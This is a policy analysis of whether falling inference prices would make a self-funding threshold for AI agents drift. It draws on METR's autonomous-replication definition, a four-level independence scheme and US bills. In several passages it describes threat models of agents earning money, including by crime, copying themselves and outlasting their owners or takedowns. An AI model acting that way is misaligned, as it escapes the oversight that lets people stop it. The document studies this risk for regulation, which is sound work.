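# Falling inference costs and the threshold for self-funding AI agents

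## Self-funding AI agents and the break-even condition

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with actions such as browsing the web, writing code or sending payments. An agent is self-funding when its income covers the cost of running it, so that it could keep operating with nobody paying for it. Some researchers treat this point as a mark of dangerous independence, and a legislature could use it as a legal threshold, with stricter rules for self-funding systems than for others. However, the cost of running an agent can change quickly for reasons unrelated to its abilities, so a threshold that depends on that cost may shift even if its wording stays the same.

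### What an agent pays for

Most current agents are built on large language models, which produce text in response to text. Training sets the values of a model's parameters (also called weights), and inference is running the trained model to produce output. Training is a large expense for the developer before anyone uses the model, while inference costs money every time the model runs. Providers usually price inference in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and charge for both input and output.

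Many users pay for access to a model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can close a user's account at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on suitable hardware that they buy or rent. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account.

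Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe how to turn such a model into an agent. A controlling program, the "scaffolding", sends the model a goal and a description of the available actions, and the model chooses an action. The scaffolding carries it out, for example by running code on a virtual machine, adds the result to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model. This continues until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Each step uses tokens whether or not it achieves anything, so the bill for a task can be many times the price of a single answer.

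### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Kinniment and colleagues worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and formerly had the name ARC Evals. The ability that concerned them was "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, whether by legitimate means such as freelancing or by crime online;
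- turn that money, or anything else of value it controls, into additional computing capacity;
- set itself up, weights and scaffolding included, on machines it has not used before, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues single out this cluster because it makes risk hard to bound. An evaluator can say something useful about a model that runs only where its developer lets it run. But once a system can spread copies of itself outside human control, they argue, the evaluator has to consider what it might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which might be improving their own scaffolding or training successors. Even crude activities such as blackmail become serious at that scale. A system can meet the definition without being able to break out of its developer's servers, because its weights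 might leak or be stolen.

Copies of an agent need hardware, and somebody has to pay for it. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor stops paying, which is a safeguard that nobody had to design. An agent with its own income lacks this safeguard. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of independent agents on the idea that an agent able to buy what it needs to keep running may continue after its operator has lost interest or disappeared.

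The METR definition does not specify how much an agent must earn to "make money." Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, models long since superseded, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. None of the tasks required an agent to earn money; the closest were setting up a Bitcoin wallet and phishing for a student's login details.

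In the same year, a member of the team drafted a more concrete danger threshold that does include money, as a personal attempt rather than a METR standard. In the draft's scenario, the agent is in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and some starting funds. To cross the threshold, it must earn more than it spends on upkeep and computing, and use the money to set up replicas with roughly the resources it began with. It must also cope with ordinary changes, such as a website closing, and be plausibly hard to shut down. The income requirement is relative to upkeep rather than a fixed sum, so it becomes easier to meet whenever upkeep gets cheaper.

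Because a laboratory cannot directly establish whether a system would amass a fortune in the real world, the draft also listed stand-in tasks for practical testing. One was to build a booking website of a kind for which a client on the freelance platform Upwork had offered about $2,000. A developer could then commit that none of its models would support an agent able to complete some fraction of the harder tasks, perhaps half. Token prices directly affect only the draft's other test, which is whether an agent can cover its own costs, because a fall in prices lowers the income the agent needs without making the website any easier to build.

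### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues put the solvency test into a formula. An agent is self-funding over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The symbols have these meanings:

- E[R] is expected revenue, where R is everything the agent earns in the period and E denotes the average over possible outcomes.
- C_inf is the cost of inference, whether the agent pays per token or rents processors to run a model itself.
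- C_tool is the cost of external tools and services.
- C_cloud is the cost of servers, containers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of transactions, chiefly the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the cost of failure: inference and service calls that the agent pays for and gets nothing from.

The right-hand side is the agent's running cost, and the agent breaks even when the two sides are equal. Only one of the five terms is purely inference cost, though C_retry also includes a good deal of it.

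The break-even condition uses expected revenue, so an agent whose income exceeds its costs on average can still run out of money in a bad week. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent keep reserves against variance and failures, but the inequality does not include the size of those reserves. Whether an agent breaks even also depends on the period measured. An agent that receives one large payment a month may break even over the month but be unable to pay for its servers in the second week. A statute that used this condition would have to specify a period, and the same agent could meet the condition over one reasonable period but not another.

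The coverage ratio, which is income divided by running cost over the same period, is more convenient than an inequality for comparing agents, or one agent at different dates. An agent is self-funding when its ratio is 1 or above. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model, MiniMax-M2.5, with a reported operating cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that cost would have a coverage ratio of 200/168, or about 1.19. Another $40 a week for servers and tools would lower it to 0.96. The two figures belong to different systems, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that a small expense can determine whether an agent near break-even is self-funding.

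Break-even is one step in a progression that Qu and colleagues divide into four levels of independence, each adding an ability to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools, on accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and break even | The host shuts down the machine or account, whatever the agent's balance |
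| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies on other machines and transfer its keys and memory to them | Takedowns that outpace the creation of new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single provider or authority acting alone |

An agent reaches Level 2 when it meets the break-even condition and controls a wallet. Qu and colleagues describe a "choke point" at this level, where the agent has capital but still runs on a particular host or behind an account that requires someone's identity. At Level 3, a line of copies persists if new copies appear faster than others can remove them, so the test is no longer financial.

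Existing systems fall well short of the upper levels. Qu and colleagues mention several agents with cryptocurrency wallets, such as the chatbot Truth Terminal. They judge that most of these agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, which leaves them exposed to any change in a platform's policy. They also report that agents in benchmark studies can earn enough on a range of tasks to cover their costs. However, those studies mostly give agents one isolated task at a time and do not require them to find the next customer.

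### Profit, self-funding and persistence

An AI agent that earns money may be profitable for its owner, self-funding, or able to persist without an owner. These conditions can occur separately, but people often treat them as the same.

Profitability for an owner is the most ordinary of them. A firm may use an agent to answer customers' questions and save far more in wages than it spends on tokens, but the agent receives none of the savings. It has no wallet and stops as soon as the firm cancels the subscription, so it remains at Level 1 in the scheme above however much it is worth to the firm. Conversely, an agent with a coverage ratio of exactly 1 is self-funding but makes no profit for anyone.

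A self-funding agent may still have an owner who controls it. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that replicates. Under independent wallets, each copy keeps what it earns, and the developer has neither control nor profit. Under a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw on one fund, which the developer can empty. Under a dual-wallet arrangement, each copy keeps a private balance and passes the developer a share of any surplus above a set level. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and dual wallets to appear earlier because they pay the developer. If they are right, the first agents to meet a self-funding threshold would mostly have an interested and possibly identifiable person behind them, unlike the ownerless agents that make self-funding alarming.

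An agent needs more than solvency to persist without an owner, as the choke point at Level 2 shows, though in some circumstances it may need less. An agent that runs on hijacked computers has almost no hosting bill, and one with a wealthy anonymous donor need not earn anything. METR's definition allows for the first case because it includes "money or other resources". Under the break-even condition, the agent on hijacked computers would count as self-funding with only a tiny income, while the agent with the donor would not count.

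The case for using self-funding as a warning sign is weaker than it may first appear, because self-funding removes only one of the means of stopping an agent, the withdrawal of money. Qu and colleagues would reply that losing this means matters, because legal liability tends to depend on an owner who can still be held responsible, and a funded agent can keep running after its owner is no longer involved. They also argue that control by cloud providers and governments would make such agents rarer but not rule them out. That argument is persuasive for agents that can move between hosts, but much less so for a solvent agent stuck on one server.

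### The legal position

Several bills in the US Congress address dangerous AI systems, and published accounts of them describe no self-funding test.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026, in a release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

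The bill would also ban systems that show any one of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, lists two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. None of these five depends on what a system earns. Reason mainly objects that the sponsors' own description of today's models already fits the list, which shows that thresholds based on capability also have problems.

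The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, according to Reason, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would address only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems.

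Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act has a similar target. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. In late September 2026, Khanna still planned to introduce the bill.

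The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading firms to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). According to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would apply to companies that make at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models whose development used at least $100 million in computing resources. Both thresholds concern the developer and don't take an agent's own income into account.

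Other bills focus on computing power or behaviour. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket's summary. Rep. Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would, among other things, fund methods of monitoring AI systems for self-preservation and self-replication. Rep. George Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would track how well frontier systems can conduct AI research on their own.

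OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also grades capabilities. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI could no longer rule out the framework's most dangerous grade, "critical", for one model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

These measures correspond to the upper end of Qu and colleagues' four levels, with self-replication at Level 3 and self-modification at Level 4. Nothing in the published descriptions corresponds to Level 2, where an agent begins to cover its own costs. Qu and colleagues use break-even to describe a stage of development and do not propose it as a legal test, although they suggest that courts might freeze or seize an agent's funds. The self-funding threshold is therefore a hypothetical rule that a legislature or a company could adopt, and the question is what effect it would have.

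### The argument for drift

The case against a fixed self-funding threshold has five steps:

1. The fixed-capability price falls steeply. This is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a set level of performance with whichever model reaches it; the research group Epoch AI puts the fall at about 13-fold a year.
2. An agent's running cost therefore falls.
3. The income open to the agent does not fall as fast.
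4. An economic threshold therefore comes to catch different systems from those its drafters had in mind.
5. The threshold therefore needs periodic recalibration, meaning a change to its number or formula so that it again catches the intended systems.

An invented example shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose an agent costs $100 a week to run, of which $80 is inference, and earns $50. Its coverage ratio is 0.5. A year later, the price of the same inference has fallen 13-fold, to about $6, while its other costs remain at $20, so it costs about $26 a week to run. If the agent still earns $50, its ratio is 1.9, and the fall in price has produced drift, because the agent is now self-funding although it is no more capable than before. If competition from other cheap agents has halved its income to $25, its ratio is 0.96 and there is no drift, because its income still falls just short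 of its costs.

The example also shows why the second step needs care. Inference became 13 times cheaper, but the agent as a whole became less than 4 times cheaper because server costs and fees did not fall with it. As inference becomes a smaller share of the total cost, further cuts in token prices reduce that total by less.

The fourth step depends on why the drafters chose self-funding as the threshold. They might choose it because an agent that pays its own costs is harder to stop. In that case, the threshold should apply to the agent in the example once its ratio reaches 1.9, because the agent then has the property that worried them. Or they might choose it as a proxy for ability, assuming that only a highly capable system could earn enough to pay its costs. In that case, the threshold should not apply to the agent, whose ability hasn't changed and may be modest. The threshold now applies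 to different systems under either motive, but only drafters who wanted to measure ability have a reason to recalibrate it.

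## How fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls

The argument for drift starts from the figure that the price of a fixed level of capability falls 13-fold a year. Researchers studying roughly the same market have also reported falls of 5-fold a year, 40% a year and almost zero. Most of these figures can be true together because they measure different prices, and an agent trying to cover its costs pays only some of them.

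### Four measures of price

Discussions of falling AI prices tend to mix four measures:

- The list price per token is what a provider posts for a particular model.
- The average price paid per token is what customers spend divided by the tokens they use. It reflects discounts and also which models customers choose.
- The cost per benchmark question at a fixed score is what the cheapest adequate model charges to answer one question from a standard test. It depends on the price of a token and on how many tokens the model needs.
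- The cost per completed task is what a buyer spends, failed attempts included, for each piece of work that passes the buyer's own check.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. In the first year, customers can buy only model A, at $10 per million tokens. It scores 70% on a benchmark, using 1,000 tokens per question, and finishes 80% of the real jobs it attempts, using 100,000 tokens per attempt. A year later, A still costs $10, but a new model, B, costs $1. B also scores 70%, but it uses twice as many tokens per question and per attempt, and finishes only 40% of real jobs. Customers now buy half their tokens from each model.

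| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of model A, per million tokens | $10 | $10 | None |
| Average price paid, per million tokens | $10 | $5.50 | 1.8-fold |
| Lowest cost per question at a score of 70% | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 5-fold |
| Lowest cost per completed job | $1.25 | $0.50 | 2.5-fold |

Real data show a similar spread. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's capability drawn from 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for quality, which counts a better model at the same price as a price cut, Zhu estimated a fall of about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Zhu did not find clear evidence that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell.

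The difference between 7% and 40% arises because providers rarely cut the price of existing models during that period and instead released better models at similar prices. Half of the total fall in Zhu's adjusted index came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. An agent that stayed on one model throughout would have saved very little. The premise of a steep fall therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the agent, or whoever maintains it, keeps switching to the cheapest model that can do the job.

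The price of a token can rise while the cost of a fixed score falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

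### Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate

The 13-fold figure comes from a study Epoch AI published in September 2026. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the method as finding the cheapest way to reach a given score at successive dates. They apply it to five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess.

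On average, the price of a given score fell 47% a quarter. A buyer who paid $1 for a given score at the start of a quarter would pay 53 cents for it at the end. Over four quarters the remaining fractions multiply:

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.079

A score that cost $1 therefore costs about 8 cents a year later, roughly a 13-fold fall. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), dates this trend from 2023. Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests that it goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Prices fell more slowly on game-based puzzles (39–43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year) than on mathematics (50–52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year).

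The most striking example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. The price fell more than 80-fold a year, six times the study's average, so the example is not typical.

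### The fall slows with age

A single average also hides how the price decline slows over time, which matters a great deal for a legal threshold. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but 32% a quarter two years later. If sustained for a year, the first rate would divide the price by about 75 and the second by about 5.

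| Age of the performance level | Fall per quarter | Price left after one quarter | Price left after four quarters | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | 0.34 | 0.34⁴ ≈ 0.013 | 75-fold |
| Average of all ages | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079 | 13-fold |
| Two years old | 32% | 0.68 | 0.68⁴ ≈ 0.21 | 4.7-fold |

The price of a new level falls less than 75-fold in its first year, because the rate of decline is already slowing. If the logarithm of the yearly multiple declined evenly between the two measured points, the price would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, or 350-fold altogether. Applying the 13-fold average to both years would give a 169-fold fall, greatly underestimating the first year's decline and somewhat overestimating the second's.

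A threshold based on the price of a newly reached ability could therefore go out of date within months, sooner than one based on an older ability. If an agent does work that AI models have been able to do for two years, the price of its inference should fall to about a fifth over the next year, a large drop but much smaller than in the GPQA example.

Other data show the same slowing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and found that the price of the highest group of scores fell 31-fold a year, against 1.7-fold for the lowest. Models reached most of the high scores only recently. In the price table of a 2025 Epoch AI study, the cheapest model to match GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $2.00 per million tokens in March 2023, $0.20 that December and $0.07 ten months later. The price fell tenfold in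 the first nine months and less than threefold in the next ten.

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it alone offers a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the early fall is partly a one-off loss of profit margin, while technical improvement could continue for longer. The 4.7-fold rate would then be a better guide to the long run than the 13-fold average. However, their summary gives no rate for levels older than two years, and the decline might keep slowing.

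### Why estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025, and then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years, and the logit is a transformation that spreads out scores close to 0 or 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score. The estimate for GPQA Diamond was −1.67, which means that the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The factor was 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The SWE-bench Verified estimate used so few models that its 90% interval ran from a slight rise in price to a 32-fold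 fall.

These results are not very far from Epoch's. The mathematics figure is close to 13, and Gundlach and colleagues' data stop before the 2026 price cuts. They also use different benchmarks from Epoch's and combine old and new levels of performance in one regression, so the two averages could differ even if both are right.

Their study also helps explain why prices fall. They used the trend for open-weight models alone, about 4.6-fold a year, because anyone can host such a model, which leaves sellers little room for profit. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4 (1/0.7). They attribute the remaining factor of roughly 3 a year (4.6/1.4) to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and more efficient model designs.

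These price declines don't make the best models cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models are larger and use many more tokens to reason. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but a better score takes 100 times as much inference, the total cost rises 10-fold. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. An agent that must use the best available model to compete for work would save nothing, so the falling price of a fixed level of capability can help only agents for which an older level is enough.

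*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into price tiers and finds much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier, below $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship prices followed no clear trend. A halving time of 1.10 years is equivalent to a fall of 47% a year, the same as Epoch's figure for a single quarter. Much of the gap arises because Du tracks list prices within each tier without holding quality constant, so a buyer who gets a far better model at the same price counts as having saved nothing. The sample is also small, with 60 price records across the three tiers, and the sorting is inconsistent, since GPT-4 is used both as an example of a flagship and as the starting point of the middle tier's decline.

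Zhu's 40% a year does adjust for quality, but it covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would ignore. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model instead of only those that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Zhu also prices tokens, so the index misses any saving from models that need fewer of them. The choice of models does not explain the whole difference, however, because even the cheapest models at each level of capability in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than other studies report. Timing is another reason, since Zhu's index did not fall at all between January and July 2026, and the data end just before OpenAI and Anthropic made a series of price cuts.

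The largest estimates are the oldest. Epoch AI's 2025 study reported that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score, including 40-fold a year for GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) implies a 64-fold fall a year.

That estimate tracks the cost of writing and correcting code over several attempts, so it is closer to agent work than an exam is. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why the 2025 range was so high. The 2025 study measured price per token, which ignores the growing number of tokens that newer models use. It also included the market's unusual first years and relied on far fewer models. Epoch AI has since conceded that the study was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained with the test in mind, and that it did not account for reasoning models.

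The choice between these estimates affects how long an agent near break-even must wait to cover its costs. The invented agent from earlier spends $80 a week on inference and $20 on everything else, and earns $50. It breaks even when its inference bill falls to $30, a 2.7-fold drop. If its income and other costs stay the same, and each rate holds steady, the wait is as follows.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time until the agent breaks even |
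|---|---|---|
| Zhu, list price of one model | 1.07-fold | 14 years |
| Zhu, list prices adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | 23 months |
| Du, economy tier | 1.9-fold | 19 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old level | 4.7-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 5 to 7 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 5 months |
| Roodman and Bye, new level | 75-fold | 3 months |

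Whether the agent changes models matters far more here than whether the true rate is 5-fold or 13-fold. An agent tied to one model would take over a decade to break even, while one that always moved to the cheapest equivalent would do so within a year on any of the average fixed-score estimates.

### What US firms paid in 2026

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, can observe the discounts customers get, which list prices leave out, and what they choose to buy, which benchmark costs leave out. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price US businesses on its platform paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, a drop of 41% in about six months. At that pace, the price would fall nearly 3-fold in a year.

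Measuring from March exaggerates the decline, because prices were at their peak for the year. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Anthropic's effective price jumped that month with the launch of Fable 5, an expensive new model. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that the later decline combined real price cuts with customers "trading down" to simpler models. For example, OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Some firms also made cheaper models the default for their staff, and the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

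Even if the cheaper models had been free, a drop in the most advanced models' share from 53% to 45% would have lowered the average price by only 15%. From August 1 to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90. Price cuts therefore probably explain more of the recent fall than customers trading down from the most advanced models. However, customers may also have moved between the cheaper models, or one company's customers may have traded down more than the average.

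A price cut lowers a self-funding agent's bill for work of the same quality, and further cuts can follow. Switching to a weaker model saves money only if the work does not need the stronger one, and an agent that already uses the cheapest adequate model cannot save more this way.

### Do investors pay for the fall?

AI companies have spent heavily while making losses, so low prices might reflect subsidies from investors more than cheaper technology. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, and expected the price curve to be much flatter after adding the losses back.

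However, a constant subsidy cannot explain a falling price. If investors always cover half the cost of inference, the price falls only as fast as the cost. Without technical progress, the subsidy would have to rise from nothing to 92% of the cost in the first year and more than 99% in the second to make the price fall 13-fold a year. Growing subsidies could explain part of the trend, but hardly several years of it.

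The open-weight evidence supports the same conclusion. Competing hosts sell these models at prices that Gundlach and colleagues expect to be close to the cost of hardware, and the lowest price for a fixed score still fell about 4.6-fold a year. Some hosts may also sell at a loss, but a developer's investors have no reason to subsidize a rival host. Du's data also suggest that much of the price of OpenAI's o1 was profit, because DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15.

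The objection is stronger as a warning that prices could rise again. If investors withdrew a subsidy worth half the cost, prices would double, and some agents that had been covering their costs would stop doing so. The effect might not last long, because the ordinary fall in price would cancel a doubling in about three months at a rate of 13-fold a year, or in five to six months at 4.7-fold.

### Do benchmarks measure useful work?

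Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and warn against reading their numbers as exact. The main danger is that cheap models may match the scores of expensive ones without matching their abilities. Developers often produce small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's answers. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may be partly an artefact.

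Test questions can also leak into training data. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and flagged six. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under two of the three statistical treatments it roughly halved how much rising capability contributed to the fall in price. Under the third, the effect was smaller and might have been zero. A benchmark could therefore rank two models correctly and still greatly misstate the gap between them.

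Zhu's correction does not apply directly to Epoch's method, but a similar correction can be used to test the estimate. If half of the 13-fold fall, measured in logarithms, were not real, the true rate would be the square root of 13, or about 3.6-fold a year. The hypothetical agent would then break even after nine months instead of five. The benchmark objection therefore weakens the first premise considerably but does not refute it.

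Costs per completed task would be better evidence, but the available figures conflict. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses measured costs per task from the firm Artificial Analysis and concludes that a given capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Zhu used token counts from the same firm and could not establish a fall. Those counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data. Zhu therefore says the counts cannot be used to test Epoch's result.

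Even these "tasks" come from a fixed set of tests, and no customer pays for the answers. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, writing as Mira, argued that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Zhu's data include two benchmarks built from economically valuable work, but with scores for only eleven models on GDPval and twelve on the Remote Labor Index, too few to show how quickly the price of work that somebody would pay for is falling.

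## Why an agent's running cost falls more slowly than model prices

The second step in the argument for drift is that an agent's running cost falls when model prices fall. The size of the drop depends on the agent's other expenses and on whether the agent uses more tokens as they get cheaper.

### Which costs follow model prices

The five cost terms in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition are inference, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. An agent that works for customers has at least two more expenses that the formula does not list separately: having its work checked and replacing any accounts that providers close.

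| Cost | What it depends on | Effect of cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Token prices and the number of tokens | Falls, unless the agent uses more tokens |
| Tools | Fees for search, data, email and other services | Little change, unless the tool is itself an AI model |
| Servers | Rent for machines and storage | Little change |
| Transactions | Number and size of payments | Little change, though percentage fees on inference purchases shrink |
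| Failed attempts | Failure rate and cost per attempt | The inference part falls, but wasted tool fees remain |
| Checking | A reviewer's time or a second model's tokens | Falls only if a model does the checking |
| Closed accounts | How often providers close them, and what a new one costs | No change |

The cost of failed attempts depends on a model's behavior as well as its price. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. All eight solved 230 of the problems, and none solved another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, probably because they could not detect when to stop. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on these 100 problems, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million. An agent that switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose part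 of the saving if that model uses more tokens on failed attempts.

Checking the agent's work could be the largest of the other costs. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee when tested on tasks from its own work. Work like this needs a reviewer, and ten minutes of review by a person paid $60 an hour costs $10 whatever happens to token prices. A second model would check the work for less, but it might miss the same errors. The agent could also leave the checking to its customers, who would presumably pay less for unchecked work.

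The cost of closed accounts, mainly from identity checks, deposits and interrupted work, is harder to estimate. An agent that loses one account a month and spends $60 replacing it pays about $2 a day, which is small for a business but not for an agent near break-even.

### A $30-a-day agent

Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run, $24 for inference and $6 for everything else. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper each year and the other costs stay the same, the inference bill falls to $1.85 after one year and the total to $7.85. After two years the total is $6.14. By then the price of inference has fallen 169-fold, but the agent's running cost has fallen less than 5-fold. Even free inference would only cut the running cost 5-fold, because the other $6 would remain.

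If the agent also uses three times as many tokens, its inference bill after the first year is 3 × $24 / 13, or $5.54. Its total running cost is $11.54, 2.6 times less than at the start.

The general formula is

C(t) = F + I · m / pᵗ

- C(t) is the daily running cost after t years.
- F is the cost of everything except inference, which the formula holds constant.
- I is the inference cost at the start.
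- m is the number of tokens the agent uses, as a multiple of the number at the start.
- p is the factor by which the price of inference falls each year.

Total running cost can fall by at most a factor of (F + I)/F, which depends only on inference's share of the original bill. The next table shows how much it falls when token use stays the same. The 4.7-fold column uses Roodman and Bye's rate for abilities that models have had for two years.

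| Inference share of the original bill | First-year fall if inference gets 4.7 times cheaper | First-year fall if inference gets 13 times cheaper | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 2.7-fold | 3.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 4.0-fold | 8.1-fold | 20-fold |

The dispute over how fast prices fall matters little for an agent that spends half its money on inference. Even if inference takes 80% of its spending, the agent's total cost differs by a factor of only 1.4 between a 4.7-fold and a 13-fold fall in price. To predict drift, a regulator would need to know what agents spend on other things, and benchmark prices don't include that spending.

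Running cost also falls early, because inference makes up 80% of the initial $30 bill, 24% of the bill after one year and only 2% after two.

The 5-fold limit depends on the other costs staying at $6. If they fell 30% a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for hardware of a given performance, the total would be $6.05 after one year and $3.08 after two. There would be no fixed limit, but the total would soon be falling at the pace of hardware prices rather than model prices. This case is optimistic because there is no reason to expect reviewers' wages and payment fees to follow hardware prices.

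### The best agent and a fixed one

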